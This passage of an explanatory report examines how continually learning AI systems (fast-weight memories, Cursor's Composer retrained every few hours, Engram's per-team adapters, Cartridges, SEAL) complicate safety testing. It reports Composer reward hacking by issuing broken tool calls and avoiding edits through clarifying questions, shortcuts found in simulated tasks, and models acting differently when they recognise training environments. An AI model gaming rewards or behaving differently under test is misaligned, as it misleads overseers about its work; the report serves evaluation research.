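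This matters for safety because developers commonly steer a model with instructions at the start of the conversation. In this design, those instructions leave the attention window after 8,000 tokens and can then affect the output only through the changes they made to the fast weights. The model may retain an instruction better than a random number, since the instruction influences the text that follows and so helps to predict it. The experiments can't show whether it does, because Tandon and colleagues used base models, which had not gone through the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

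The model also trains on its own writing, taking a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens it generates. To check that this does no harm, Tandon and colleagues gave the model 8,000 tokens from a book and had it write 8,000 more. Measured with a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, the combined text was more predictable than the equivalent from a full-attention transformer, and the roughly 20 samples the researchers read looked reasonable. The test covered about eight updates on the model's own text, and an agent working on a programming task for a day would go through many more.

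### Nested Learning and Hope

Google's next design varies the speed of learning across the network. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer as having two extreme speeds, with attention responding to every token and the feed-forward layers never changing after training. They add intermediate speeds by replacing each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Each block gathers gradients over a set number of tokens and then changes once. With intervals of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, for instance, a 5,000-token prompt would change the first block ten times, the second twice and the third not at all. If a fast block overwrites information, a slower block may still hold it.

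The Hope model puts such a chain after a modified version of Titans. In Titans, slow weights produce the keys and values and set the learning and forgetting rates. In Hope, all of these come from memories that also change during reading, so the text affects the training rule as well as the stored content.

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch at two sizes, 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger model averaged 58.0% on a group of language and reasoning tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. When they hid a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens, Hope found it 24.8% of the time, Titans 21.2% and a transformer 40.8%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention reached 42.4%, so the weakness in exact recall comes from replacing attention, not from adding the chain of blocks.

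They also converted existing Llama 3 models, the larger with eight billion weights, by making their feed-forward layers updatable and training them on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, the models read material on two rarely spoken languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated from both into English. A comparison model that relied on its context alone translated much worse than when it had studied one language at a time. A model with three additional levels of memory almost matched the comparison model's single-language scores. This suggests that harmful material could also keep its influence while a model reads a great deal of other text, so a tester cannot assume that its effect wears off.

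Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is less impressed. In *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Liu says the method is probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu also warns that a model with several learning systems running in parallel becomes hard to control, because it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. That would make a failed test harder to investigate.

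### Successors in 2026 and use in large models

Several papers from 2026 add fast weights to existing models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method called In-Place TTT, which updates part of the model's existing feed-forward layers and so needs no separate module. The paper's own contribution is to train the fast weights to predict the network's internal representation of the next position, instead of a stand-in built from neighbouring ones. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes such updates selective and measures how much they slow Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and how much memory they add. *Titan-Llama* (2026) replaces long-range attention in a pre-trained model with memory modules.

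These conversions complicate certification more than new designs do. A company could add a memory that learns to an open model that has a published safety report. That report would not cover the memory's updates or any further training that the conversion required.

Other work changes the structure of the memory. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), the layers share one memory instead of each having its own, which improved language modelling without enlarging the memory. With a shared memory, a tester could no longer trace a change in behaviour to the memory of a single layer. *Modular TTT* (2026) provides standard components that researchers can combine into variants and compare, so the number of update rules in use is likely to grow.

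Whether any large model already uses such layers depends on how broadly one defines them. Tandon and colleagues note that Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, can be derived from the same key-value rule. Its state is a grid of numbers that changes by much the same update as in the worked example, with forgetting added. Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this layer at large scale. Simple fast weights have moved beyond small experiments, though few people would describe Kimi Linear as a model that keeps training. The more elaborate memories have so far appeared in research models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, the largest model for end-to-end training had three billion, and the largest Hope model had eight billion. The roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Transformer, said that Hope was for now "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

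### Are fast weights only working memory?

At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that if models keep learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". One can object that memory modules do not warrant this concern, because an ordinary transformer's cache also changes with every token and nobody repeats the safety evaluation for that reason. The equivalences proved by Sun, Li and colleagues support the objection by showing that attention is itself a kind of test-time training. *Nested Learning* also supports it, classifying these methods as in-context learning because what the model has learned disappears with the context.

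The objection is correct for a system that starts every conversation from W₀, keeps its slow weights fixed and deletes W at the end. The fast weights after t tokens are then

W_t = F(θ₀; x₁, …, x_t)

where F is the reading procedure and x₁ to x_t are the tokens of this conversation. Nothing else enters the formula. If two users type the same text, they get the same memory, and a tester can reproduce it. Testers also cannot forget to switch the learning on, as they can with the methods in the previous section, because the model has no other way of reading.

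Even so, a memory that resets could weaken refusals within one long conversation. End-to-end training takes gradient steps on plain text, and such steps weakened refusals in some models in experiments by Antonelli and colleagues. However, their models had never been prepared for such updates, whereas end-to-end training prepares its models in the outer loop. A developer could include refusals in that preparation by training the starting weights so that the model still refuses after reading 100,000 tokens has changed its weights. None of the four main papers on these designs reports trying this or running any safety test.

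The objection fails if the state is kept after the session ends. Saving it takes little storage. The 760-million-weight version of the end-to-end model has 88 million fast weights, which take up about 176 megabytes at two bytes each. A company that wants an assistant to remember its users has a reason to keep these weights. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier robotics experiment in which a controller that learned from video improved much more when it never reset. The formula for W_t still holds, but the tokens now include everything the user has ever typed. Someone who exchanges 20,000 tokens with the assistant on each of 250 working days reaches five million in a year. At one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, that is 5,000 steps, compared with 128 for the longest texts in the experiments.

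Sharing the state between users removes the remaining guarantee. Suppose one user's conversation leaves the single-number memory at W = 1.5, and the next user's conversation starts from there. A query with k = 1 returns 1.5, whereas a fresh memory would return 0. The answer no longer depends only on the second user's text, so a tester who replays that text from W₀ will not reproduce it. A hostile user could also deliberately write into the memory that others will read from.

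Hope can fall on either side of this line. *Nested Learning* describes one variant in which each faster block returns to its starting values at the end of its context, but it also argues for systems that manage their knowledge continually, with no boundary between training and use. If an operator lets the slowest blocks keep their changes between sessions, Hope is a continual learner in the full sense. A customer therefore can't tell much from the architecture's name about whether an old test still applies. The customer needs to know what the system keeps when a session ends, how long it keeps it, and who else uses the system.

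### Testing with long inputs and used memories

Most standard safety tests are too short for these models. The end-to-end model's weights do not change until it has processed about 1,000 tokens. The harmful requests in AdvBench are about a sentence long, so a tester who gave the model every request, each in a fresh conversation with a short answer, would test only the starting weights. In a chain of blocks like Hope's, the input has to exceed the longest update interval before every block has changed at least once. Testers therefore need to ask the same questions after inputs of several lengths, up to the longest that the product accepts.

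The content of those inputs matters as much as their length. In the worked example, each repetition of the same token halves the gradient, so the memory changes less and less. A million tokens of repetitive filler could leave the memory almost where it was after the first few thousand, which would make the test less demanding than its length suggests. Books are better, but they differ from sessions with an assistant, which contain corrections, changes of subject, error messages from tools, and long stretches of the model's own writing. A realistic test would replay such sessions.

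Such tests are practical if the evaluator saves the memory at the end of each session. Suppose an evaluator wants to give a model 500 requests after each of 100 sessions of 128,000 tokens. Rereading the session before every request would take 6.4 billion tokens. Reading each session once and copying the saved memory takes 12.8 million, plus the requests. Each request needs its own copy because the first request could otherwise alter the memory used to answer the second.

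If the provider keeps a user's memory between sessions, the evaluator has to build up memory states by simulating months of use, rather than test only single sessions. If many people share a memory, the simulated users must also include some who try to corrupt it.

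## Cursor's Composer, a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Composer is an AI coding model made by the company Cursor. It works as an agent, reading and editing a project's files and running commands to carry out a user's request. In March 2026, Cursor described how it retrains Composer on its users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. These updates carry over from one version to the next and affect everyone who uses the new version, whereas a memory module can start afresh in each conversation.

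### The five-hour cycle

Developers usually train coding agents by reinforcement learning in simulation, with programming tasks set up on virtual machines. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, so they also train on real user sessions, a method they call real-time reinforcement learning. Cursor first used it on Tab, its autocomplete model.

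Each cycle starts with a checkpoint that people are already using. Cursor records how they respond, collects billions of tokens from these sessions, and converts the responses into rewards. It has not published the formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, mentions signals that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's work, but gives no details.

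Cursor uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on several test suites to check for significant drops in performance, and deploys it if the results are good. One suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, while the median task description is only 390 characters long.

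Cursor starts each update itself, so it can test the new weights before anyone uses them. This is impossible with the imaginary CodeBot. But every weight can change and each update builds on the last, so Composer can move steadily further from θ₀.

### Why the data should come from the current model

Training data is on-policy if the model in training also produced the data. Let π_θ(a) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives response a, and R(a) the reward for it. The average reward J rises fastest in the direction

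∇J(θ) = E[R(a) ∇ log π_θ(a)], with a drawn from π_θ

where E is the average over the current model's own responses. An older model's responses come in the wrong proportions. Suppose the old version asked a clarifying question in 10% of sessions and the current one asks in 40%. To correct for this, the trainer has to count each old session with a question four times, and each session without one two-thirds of a time. The estimate then depends heavily on a small number of sessions. In long sessions the correction factors multiply. If each of 50 steps is 5% more likely under the current model, the whole session has to count about 11 times.

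Without the correction, training can overshoot. For example, users of the old version may have welcomed questions because it asked too few. Once the model asks often enough, the old data still pushes it to ask more. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of over-optimising as a reason to keep the data fresh. They add that even on-policy data is noisy, so each update needs a lot of it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, gives part of the reason on the Sequoia Capital podcast. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the trainer can compare the attempts, but a real user provides only one.

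For an evaluator, release is part of the training process, because Cursor has to give each version to users to collect the data for the next.

### Results for Composer 1.5

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B testing, which gives different groups of users different versions at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before the user gets a result, fell by 10.3%.

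Cursor does not give the starting rates, the number of users or the number of updates. A percentage change in latency has to be relative, so the other two figures probably are as well. In that case, if 20% of sessions drew a dissatisfied message before, about 19.4% did afterwards. That is a modest gain, though across a million sessions it would mean about 6,000 fewer complaints.

The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewards, so they could improve even if the model were exploiting a flaw in the reward. For example, if the model avoided difficult edits, a larger share of the edits it did make would probably persist.

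### Up to 67 versions during a two-week test

The fastest pace Cursor reports is one checkpoint every five hours, or about 34 a week. At that rate, a two-week outside evaluation could span 67 versions. The true number may be lower, because Cursor may not always update that often and some updates may fail its tests.

An evaluator who tests the live product could therefore be testing dozens of models. If the second week's results differ from the first week's, the cause could be a change in the model or the choice of questions. Testing a saved copy of one checkpoint avoids this problem, but Cursor may have replaced that checkpoint 67 times by the last day of the evaluation. Cursor could also pause its updates during the evaluation. The training data would stay on-policy, since users would keep using the old version, but the company would give up as many as 67 updates.

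Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose Cursor compares each version only with the one before, and its tests cannot detect a fall of less than 0.1 points. Over 67 updates, the score could drop by almost 6.7 points without any update failing the tests. Comparing new versions with a fixed early version would reveal this drop, if the tests measured the ability that had declined.

Keeping the old versions would make later investigation much easier. Dzhulgakov puts Composer 2 at one terabyte, so two weeks of full copies would take 67 terabytes, which is little storage for a company with tens of thousands of specialised chips. If a fault appeared in one version and remained in all later ones, an investigator could find the first faulty version in seven tests by halving the range of versions each time.

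Five versions a day is also far fewer than the 720,000 in Chan's thought experiment. Cursor can run automated tests on every version, but it can't repeat the weeks of expert work behind a full safety report each time.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the reward penalises complex code, for instance, a model may learn to split its code into artificially small functions. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

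The first involved the tools that Composer calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeds with probability p. A genuine attempt then averages 2p − 1, while a broken call gets the example discarded, which counts as 0. Composer therefore has an incentive to make the broken call whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.2, for example, a genuine attempt averages −0.6.

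The model never trains on discarded examples, so they cannot directly teach it to break its calls. But each failed attempt makes attempts at similar tasks less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, other responses, including broken calls, become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the calculation above, they would then receive −1, which is never better than attempting the task. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the behaviour.

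In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so more questions could at first have looked like an improvement. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise Composer's behaviour.

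Testing the original weights could not have revealed either behavior, because Composer acquired both in later training. The faults were in the update procedure, one in a rule for filtering data and the other in the reward function. Someone who reviewed the filtering rule before release might have predicted the broken calls, and a trial run of the whole update cycle with simulated users might have exposed both problems.

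Cursor's tests of each update could easily have missed these behaviors too. A broken tool call on a task Composer would have failed anyway hardly changes its score on a pass-or-fail benchmark. A model that rarely edits might even do better on some tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, for example, lists an "eager editing" evaluation, which checks how the model responds to questions that call for no code changes.

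### Can users catch what tests miss?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores the data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

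Cursor's own examples give this argument limited support. In the clarifying-questions case, users' responses did not correct the behaviour because the reward function did not capture the problem. Cursor had to find it by monitoring the editing rate.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulated tasks, without any users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found and diagnosed these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools.

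Users are a weaker check on harms they do not notice, such as insecure code that works. As an invented example, suppose users keep 80% of secure edits. They spot the flaw in 5% of insecure edits and reject those, but keep 85% of the rest because insecure edits are simpler. Overall they keep about 81% of insecure edits, so a reward for edits that persist favours the insecure ones. The same problem arises whenever a flaw is hard to see and the flawed version is slightly more convenient. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, while a security hole may take months to be discovered.

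A user who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain. A reward that perfectly captured users' wishes could therefore still weaken the model's refusals, because the people harmed have no part in the conversation. Cursor reports no such change in Composer, but user feedback would be a poor way to detect one.

### Safety tests and other missing details

Jackson and colleagues refer to several suites of checks before each deployment but name only CursorBench. The others may include safety tests, but the team mentions none. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists five evaluations besides CursorBench, covering ambiguous requests, following instructions, unwanted edits, the quality of code and comments, and interruptions by the user. Cursor's team does not present any of these as a safety test or say which ones run in the five-hour cycle.

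An outsider would also need to know how large a fall in performance blocks an update, how often that happens, and whether Cursor can quickly restore an earlier version. It is also unclear whether Cursor keeps its engineers' sessions out of the training data. CursorBench tasks come from these sessions, so without a filter Composer could train on the work later used to test it. A related mistake affected Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but Cursor could not tell how large it was.

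Even a clean benchmark may not predict how a model behaves with users. Cassano says models sometimes recognise a simulated environment during training and behave differently there. Cursor runs CursorBench on the same system of virtual machines that it uses for simulated training.

### Composer 2, Composer 2.5 and other developers

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. The technical report covers only training in simulation, but a couple of weeks after the launch, Cassano confirmed on the Sequoia Capital podcast that Cursor was also using real-time reinforcement learning and shipping a new version every few hours. Cassano did not say which Composer model this applied to, but the conversation was about Composer 2, so the practice very probably continued with that model.

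Cassano expects the interval between updates to lengthen eventually, because longer tasks take longer to produce feedback. The method cannot train a model from scratch, since people will not use a bad model long enough to improve it. Each new generation therefore still begins with a conventional release that testers can examine.

There is less evidence about Composer 2.5, which followed in May. Cursor's announcement describes new training methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, but does not mention real-time training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, does not mention it either, and reports that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe. These omissions do not show that the practice stopped, because the Composer 2 report also left it out.

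Users cannot easily tell whether an update has made the model worse. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance*, one user complained that the model had gone from excellent to going in circles within three days. The user suspected the five-hour update cycle but admitted they did not know the cause. Harder tasks or chance could also explain the apparent decline. In another thread, *Composer 2.5 degradation or redirect*, someone replied to a user that a single request's ID was not enough to diagnose a general decline. A version number on every answer would help users and Cursor check whether a complaint followed an update.

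Cursor has since shifted its attention to larger models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that the product was now called Grok Build. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* links to a model card with safeguard evaluations and does not mention real-time training. If Cursor did retrain Grok 4.7 in real time, the card would describe only the version that was tested.

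Public accounts of similar systems are scarce. The closest is RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation for a set of training tools. It explains how to build such a cycle for code completion. Users accept or reject suggestions, the system updates the model on-policy, and an A/B test compares acceptance rates before the new model goes into production. The documentation gives developers instructions but no evidence that another company runs the cycle at Cursor's scale. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company uses developer feedback to improve custom models for its Copilot assistant, but it delivers these improvements as new releases rather than updates every few hours.

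## Models retrained on one organisation's data, and the companies pursuing continual learning

Cursor's customers all use the same Composer model, apart from brief A/B tests. Engram, a start-up with roots in Stanford University's AI laboratory, trains a separate model for each team on that team's documents and conversations. An evaluator of Engram's models would have to track many private models at once, each changing as it trains on a different team's data.

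### What Engram trains, and on what

Engram launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding. Quartz (2026) listed Microsoft, the workspace company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as early partners. Two of the founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain the company's method in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning*.

A team's workspace holds years of documents and, increasingly, its conversations with AI agents and the corrections it gave them. Engram turns this material into training data and uses it to train adapters, which are small additions to an existing model, such as those LoRA produces. This requires access to the model's weights. Biderman says Engram could work with the owner of a closed model, but open models are easiest. A typical Engram model is therefore an open model, which its developer may have tested before release, plus an adapter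 the developer has never seen.

The commercial reason for retraining is cost, because an agent that knows nothing about a company has to search and reread the same files for every request. Biderman says a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens that would take the best frontier models 100,000. The launch announcement, carried by VCAOnline, gives the figure as "up to 100x fewer tokens", which is also a best case rather than an average.

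In Lin's view, a network cannot cleanly separate learning facts from learning skills, and Engram's methods do not distinguish between them. A tester should therefore expect an adapter to change the model's behaviour as well as add facts, even though Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Engram's design separates a "memory" layer from a "reasoning and inference" layer.

Biderman also wants to filter the training data as little as possible. Biderman argues that people watch a lot of rubbish on TikTok without serious ill effects, and that models should be equally robust. This robustness is still a research goal, and Biderman concedes that training on such data "without destroying the model" is hard. Until models are that robust, light filtering can let a team's bad habits into its model along with its expertise.

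### The product and the ambition

Engram's slogan is that its models are "always training", and Calcalist reported that they adapt "within seconds or hours", but the company has not published a retraining schedule for customers. Engram's first product was an interface for building agents that work in large shared workspaces, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Engram*, checked in August 2026. The company was still developing agents with Notion and models with Harvey, and its Microsoft 365 work was a pilot.

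The best evidence about current practice is an experiment in Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026). Engram took three workspaces: the files of a synthetic law firm (about 100 million tokens), the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, and its own Notion pages. Other models wrote a set of notes for each workspace. Engram then used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter for an open model, which practised answering questions using the notes and the original files but never wrote notes itself.

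Engram's trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same model with the same notes but no training. They also beat frontier models that had the notes. Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as building the notes. A seven-point gain on the 125-question law-firm test would be about nine questions, so chance could explain part of a gain that small. The comparison with frontier models also favours Engram's models, because only they had been trained on similar tasks.

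Engram trained each model once. After 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, a trained model still did better than an untrained one, because it had learned general strategies for using notes. Engram concludes that a model does not need retraining after every edit. A customer could then keep the model's weights fixed for long periods and change only the notes, and such a model is much easier to test than one that is always being trained.

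The reward in this experiment combined accuracy with a penalty for cost, and a setting called λ controlled the balance between them. It did not reward the model for maintaining its refusals or respecting the confidentiality of files. A high λ also favours reading fewer sources, which saves money when the notes are right but could spread an error when they are wrong.

### Cartridges: documents compressed into a trained memory

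Jack Morris, another Engram founder, explains in AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026) why training a model to predict the next tokens of some documents, the obvious method, fails to teach it their contents. In an example based on financial reports, the training error falls to about 0.0001, but the text the model generates collapses. A model trained this way can answer a question only if the question and its answer already appear together in the training data.

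*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) offers a better method. Sabri Eyuboglu later became Engram's chief technology officer, and AI Engineer's profile counts the paper among the company's technical foundations. The method starts from the cache of keys and values that a transformer builds as it reads. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, this cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token, so a 30,000-token article needs about 10 gigabytes. On the podcast, Biderman said one Wikipedia article needs 80 gigabytes, but that would correspond to a text of about 240,000 tokens. Even 10 gigabytes is a lot for one article, since the weights of the whole model take only about 140 gigabytes and hold a good deal of the internet.

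A Cartridge is a much smaller cache that nobody obtains by reading. Gradient steps produce it, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Eyuboglu and colleagues call their training method self-study. The program shows the model a piece of the document collection and has it hold a conversation with itself about that piece, asking and answering questions. It then removes the document, puts the Cartridge in its place, and adjusts the Cartridge until the model's predictions match those it made with the document in view. With c for the piece of text, x for the conversation and Z for the Cartridge, training minimises

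Σ_i KL( p(· | c, x_<i) ‖ p(· | Z, x_<i) )

where p is the model's distribution over the next token, x_<i is the conversation up to token i, and KL is a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The sum is zero if the model behaves in that conversation exactly as if it were still looking at the document.

On difficult tests with long documents, Cartridges matched the accuracy of a model with the full text in its context window, while using 38.6 times less memory and allowing 26.4 times the throughput. At that ratio, the 10 gigabytes above would shrink to about 250 megabytes. The method also let a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens use a 484,000-token textbook on the Kalamang language. Training took about half an hour on eight H100 chips for a model with eight billion weights. That is practical for a collection that many people consult, but too slow to repeat after every message.

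Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing the same material in a LoRA adapter. As they enlarged the adapter, the model's score on an unrelated general-knowledge test fell sharply, whereas with a Cartridge it hardly changed. So the choice of adapter affects how much of an earlier capability test still applies.

A Cartridge is easy to remove, like a note, but harder to inspect. An auditor can search notes for a harmful instruction, but a Cartridge consists of numbers that correspond to no text anyone wrote, so the auditor has to question the model and infer what the Cartridge contains. Cartridges can also work together without further training. A company with 20 of them, one per department or project, could load more than a million combinations, and testing each Cartridge alone would not show how they interact.

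### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In self-study, people design the instructions that start each conversation. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives more of this work to the model. Their system, SEAL, reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", the data for its own next fine-tuning. For a factual passage, the edit lists statements that follow from it. A LoRA update then trains the model on the edit.

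In SEAL, a model learns to write good edits by trial and error. An inner loop trains the model on a candidate edit, then tests how well the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop keeps the edits that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more like them. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after studying one passage.

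| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 |
| The passage and its own statements, before learning to write edits | 39.7 |
| The passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| The passage and its own statements, after learning to write edits | 47.0 |

Training on the passage alone added less than one point, which is consistent with Morris's warning. After practice, a small model wrote slightly more useful study material for itself than a much larger one did. In a second experiment, the self-edit specified training settings for coloured-grid puzzles, and success rose from 20% to 72.5%. That test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

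Each result in the table comes from a single update. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model study a series of passages and keep every update, its accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated. The model did not collapse, but SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this forgetting. The questions covered only the studied passages, so the experiment does not show whether other abilities, or refusals, would fade at the same rate.

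SEAL complicates the idea of testing an update procedure. If e_t is the edit that the model with weights θ_t writes about new material C, then

θ_{t+1} = Train(θ_t, e_t), with e_t drawn from π(· | C; θ_t)

Training changes the model's weights, and those weights also determine what the next training data will be. Someone who examines the edits the model writes at θ₀ therefore learns little about those it will write at θ₁₀₀, even about the same document. This loop can also make the model worse, since a model that has become inaccurate about facts will write inaccurate study notes and train on them.

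Engram wants a loop of this sort. Morris reports that the company's early experiments plateaued because a model eventually learns everything in a fixed set of synthetic data. Morris describes a remedy in which the improved model generates harder material for the next round, much as the Go program AlphaGo created stronger opponents by playing itself. Errors in the generated material would be harder to catch than in Go, because a company's email has no equivalent of Go's fixed rule for who won.

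### The wider push since 2025

Much of the current interest in continual learning goes back to a June 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had tried to use language models for routine editorial work and found that they did not improve with practice as an employee would. Patel argued that employees are valuable largely because they build up context and correct small mistakes over months. Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom tries once and is sent away after a mistake. Each new student reads the teacher's notes on what went wrong before trying, but no student learns to play this way, however good the notes are.

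Google has published the most designs that would let a model learn as it reads, including Titans and Hope. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Biderman recalled that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said at a recent event that memory and continual learning need new breakthroughs. Biderman's impression is that the frontier laboratories are all working on the problem but treat it as a product feature and put most of their money and talent into larger general models.

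The products OpenAI and Anthropic have released so far fit that impression. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein writes that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes on their preferences and feedback. These features store text and do not change the models' weights.

As of December 2026, no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known to change its weights from live use. Cursor's Composer is still the clearest public case of a widely used model that learned this way, but Cursor no longer mentions the practice in its recent announcements.

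Several new firms are trying to go further:

- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed started Oak Lab. Sutton was an author of *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), which found that standard networks trained on a very long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, until they do no better than a shallow network.
- Yejin Choi, who warned at Davos that continual learning could invalidate earlier safety tests, now leads a company in the field with Carlos Guestrin. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* announces $110 million in funding and offers businesses specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work". It mentions refining skills, tools and the coordination of agents, and does not specify how much of the learning would change weights.
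- First Person Labs, the subject of Hornstein's article, wants to make models more personal than ChatGPT's memory or Claude Code's notes allow.

Oak Lab's research background raises another problem for testers. A model could keep all its measured skills but lose the ability to learn from corrections, and no ordinary benchmark would detect that loss.

### Will weights or notes win?

Researchers agree that AI systems need to accumulate experience. Some expect it to go into the models' weights soon, in which case testers would face many models whose weights keep changing. Others expect long contexts and well-kept notes to be enough.

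Engram's founders give three reasons to train an organisation's knowledge into a model's weights instead of having the model look it up. Rereading is expensive, and Biderman expects each person's work soon to generate tens of millions of tokens a day. Search works only with the right query, and in Biderman's experience models often fail to produce one. Lin adds that a colleague who has absorbed the company's work may point out a connection nobody asked about, whereas a search system returns only results for the query. Lin said the next year or two might bring an AI "intern" that visibly improves as people teach it.

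The size of industrial document collections supports the same conclusion. Morris said in an earlier talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2025), that these collections run to billions or trillions of tokens, and that a design that processes long inputs with less compute doesn't necessarily reason well over them.

One argument for notes is that they are improving quickly. *Memora scales agent memory to boost long-horizon productivity* (Potts, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that separates what an agent stores from how it later finds it, which addresses part of Biderman's complaint about search. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) covers work by Meta, MIT and the University of Washington in which a model edits its own context instead of relying on fixed rules for summarising and retrieval. The researchers report substantial improvements in performance and computing efficiency. Employees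 can also read, correct and delete notes, and the company can keep them when it switches to a better model, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained for.

That last advantage is important because models improve so quickly. Biderman estimates that training on a customer's data puts the customer three to six months ahead of general models. A business might reasonably wait for skills that the next general model will have anyway. Waiting does not help with private facts, which no general model will learn, but notes can supply many of those.

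Engram's November results suggest that the two approaches will probably combine. The company was founded to put knowledge into weights, but it got its gains by training models to use notes better. The changing facts stayed in the notes, while the skill of consulting them was trained into the weights. This partly answers Patel's saxophone example, because the student still needs to practise, but only occasionally. If companies keep facts and skills separate in this way, weights will change from time to time, in training runs that a company starts deliberately and whose results it could test before release. Learning after every conversation seems further off. It would need a remedy for the forgetting that SEAL showed, and Hassabis's remark implies that Google does not have one ready.

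### One model per customer

Even occasional training creates a problem if every customer has its own model. Lin imagines a world where everyone has a model that really differs from everyone else's, and Biderman speaks of "hundreds of millions of them". An evaluator can certify the base model they share, but each customer would be using a version with further training.

Sampling would help detect widespread faults. Suppose 10,000 teams each have an adapter, and a flaw in the training method weakens refusals in a fifth of the adapters. An evaluator who tests 14 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty adapter. Rare faults are much harder to rule out. If the evaluator tests 300 adapters and all pass, the usual statistical bound still allows about 1% of the total, or 100 adapters, to be faulty, and the test can't identify which. If the company retrains every adapter weekly, the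 result also applies only to that week's adapters.

The important faults here are likely to be rare, because each model is trained on different data. A security firm's documents are full of working exploits, and a model trained on them may be far better at attacking software than the base model. Testing the adapters of ten marketing departments would not reveal this, so the evaluator would need to know what each customer does and choose the sample accordingly.

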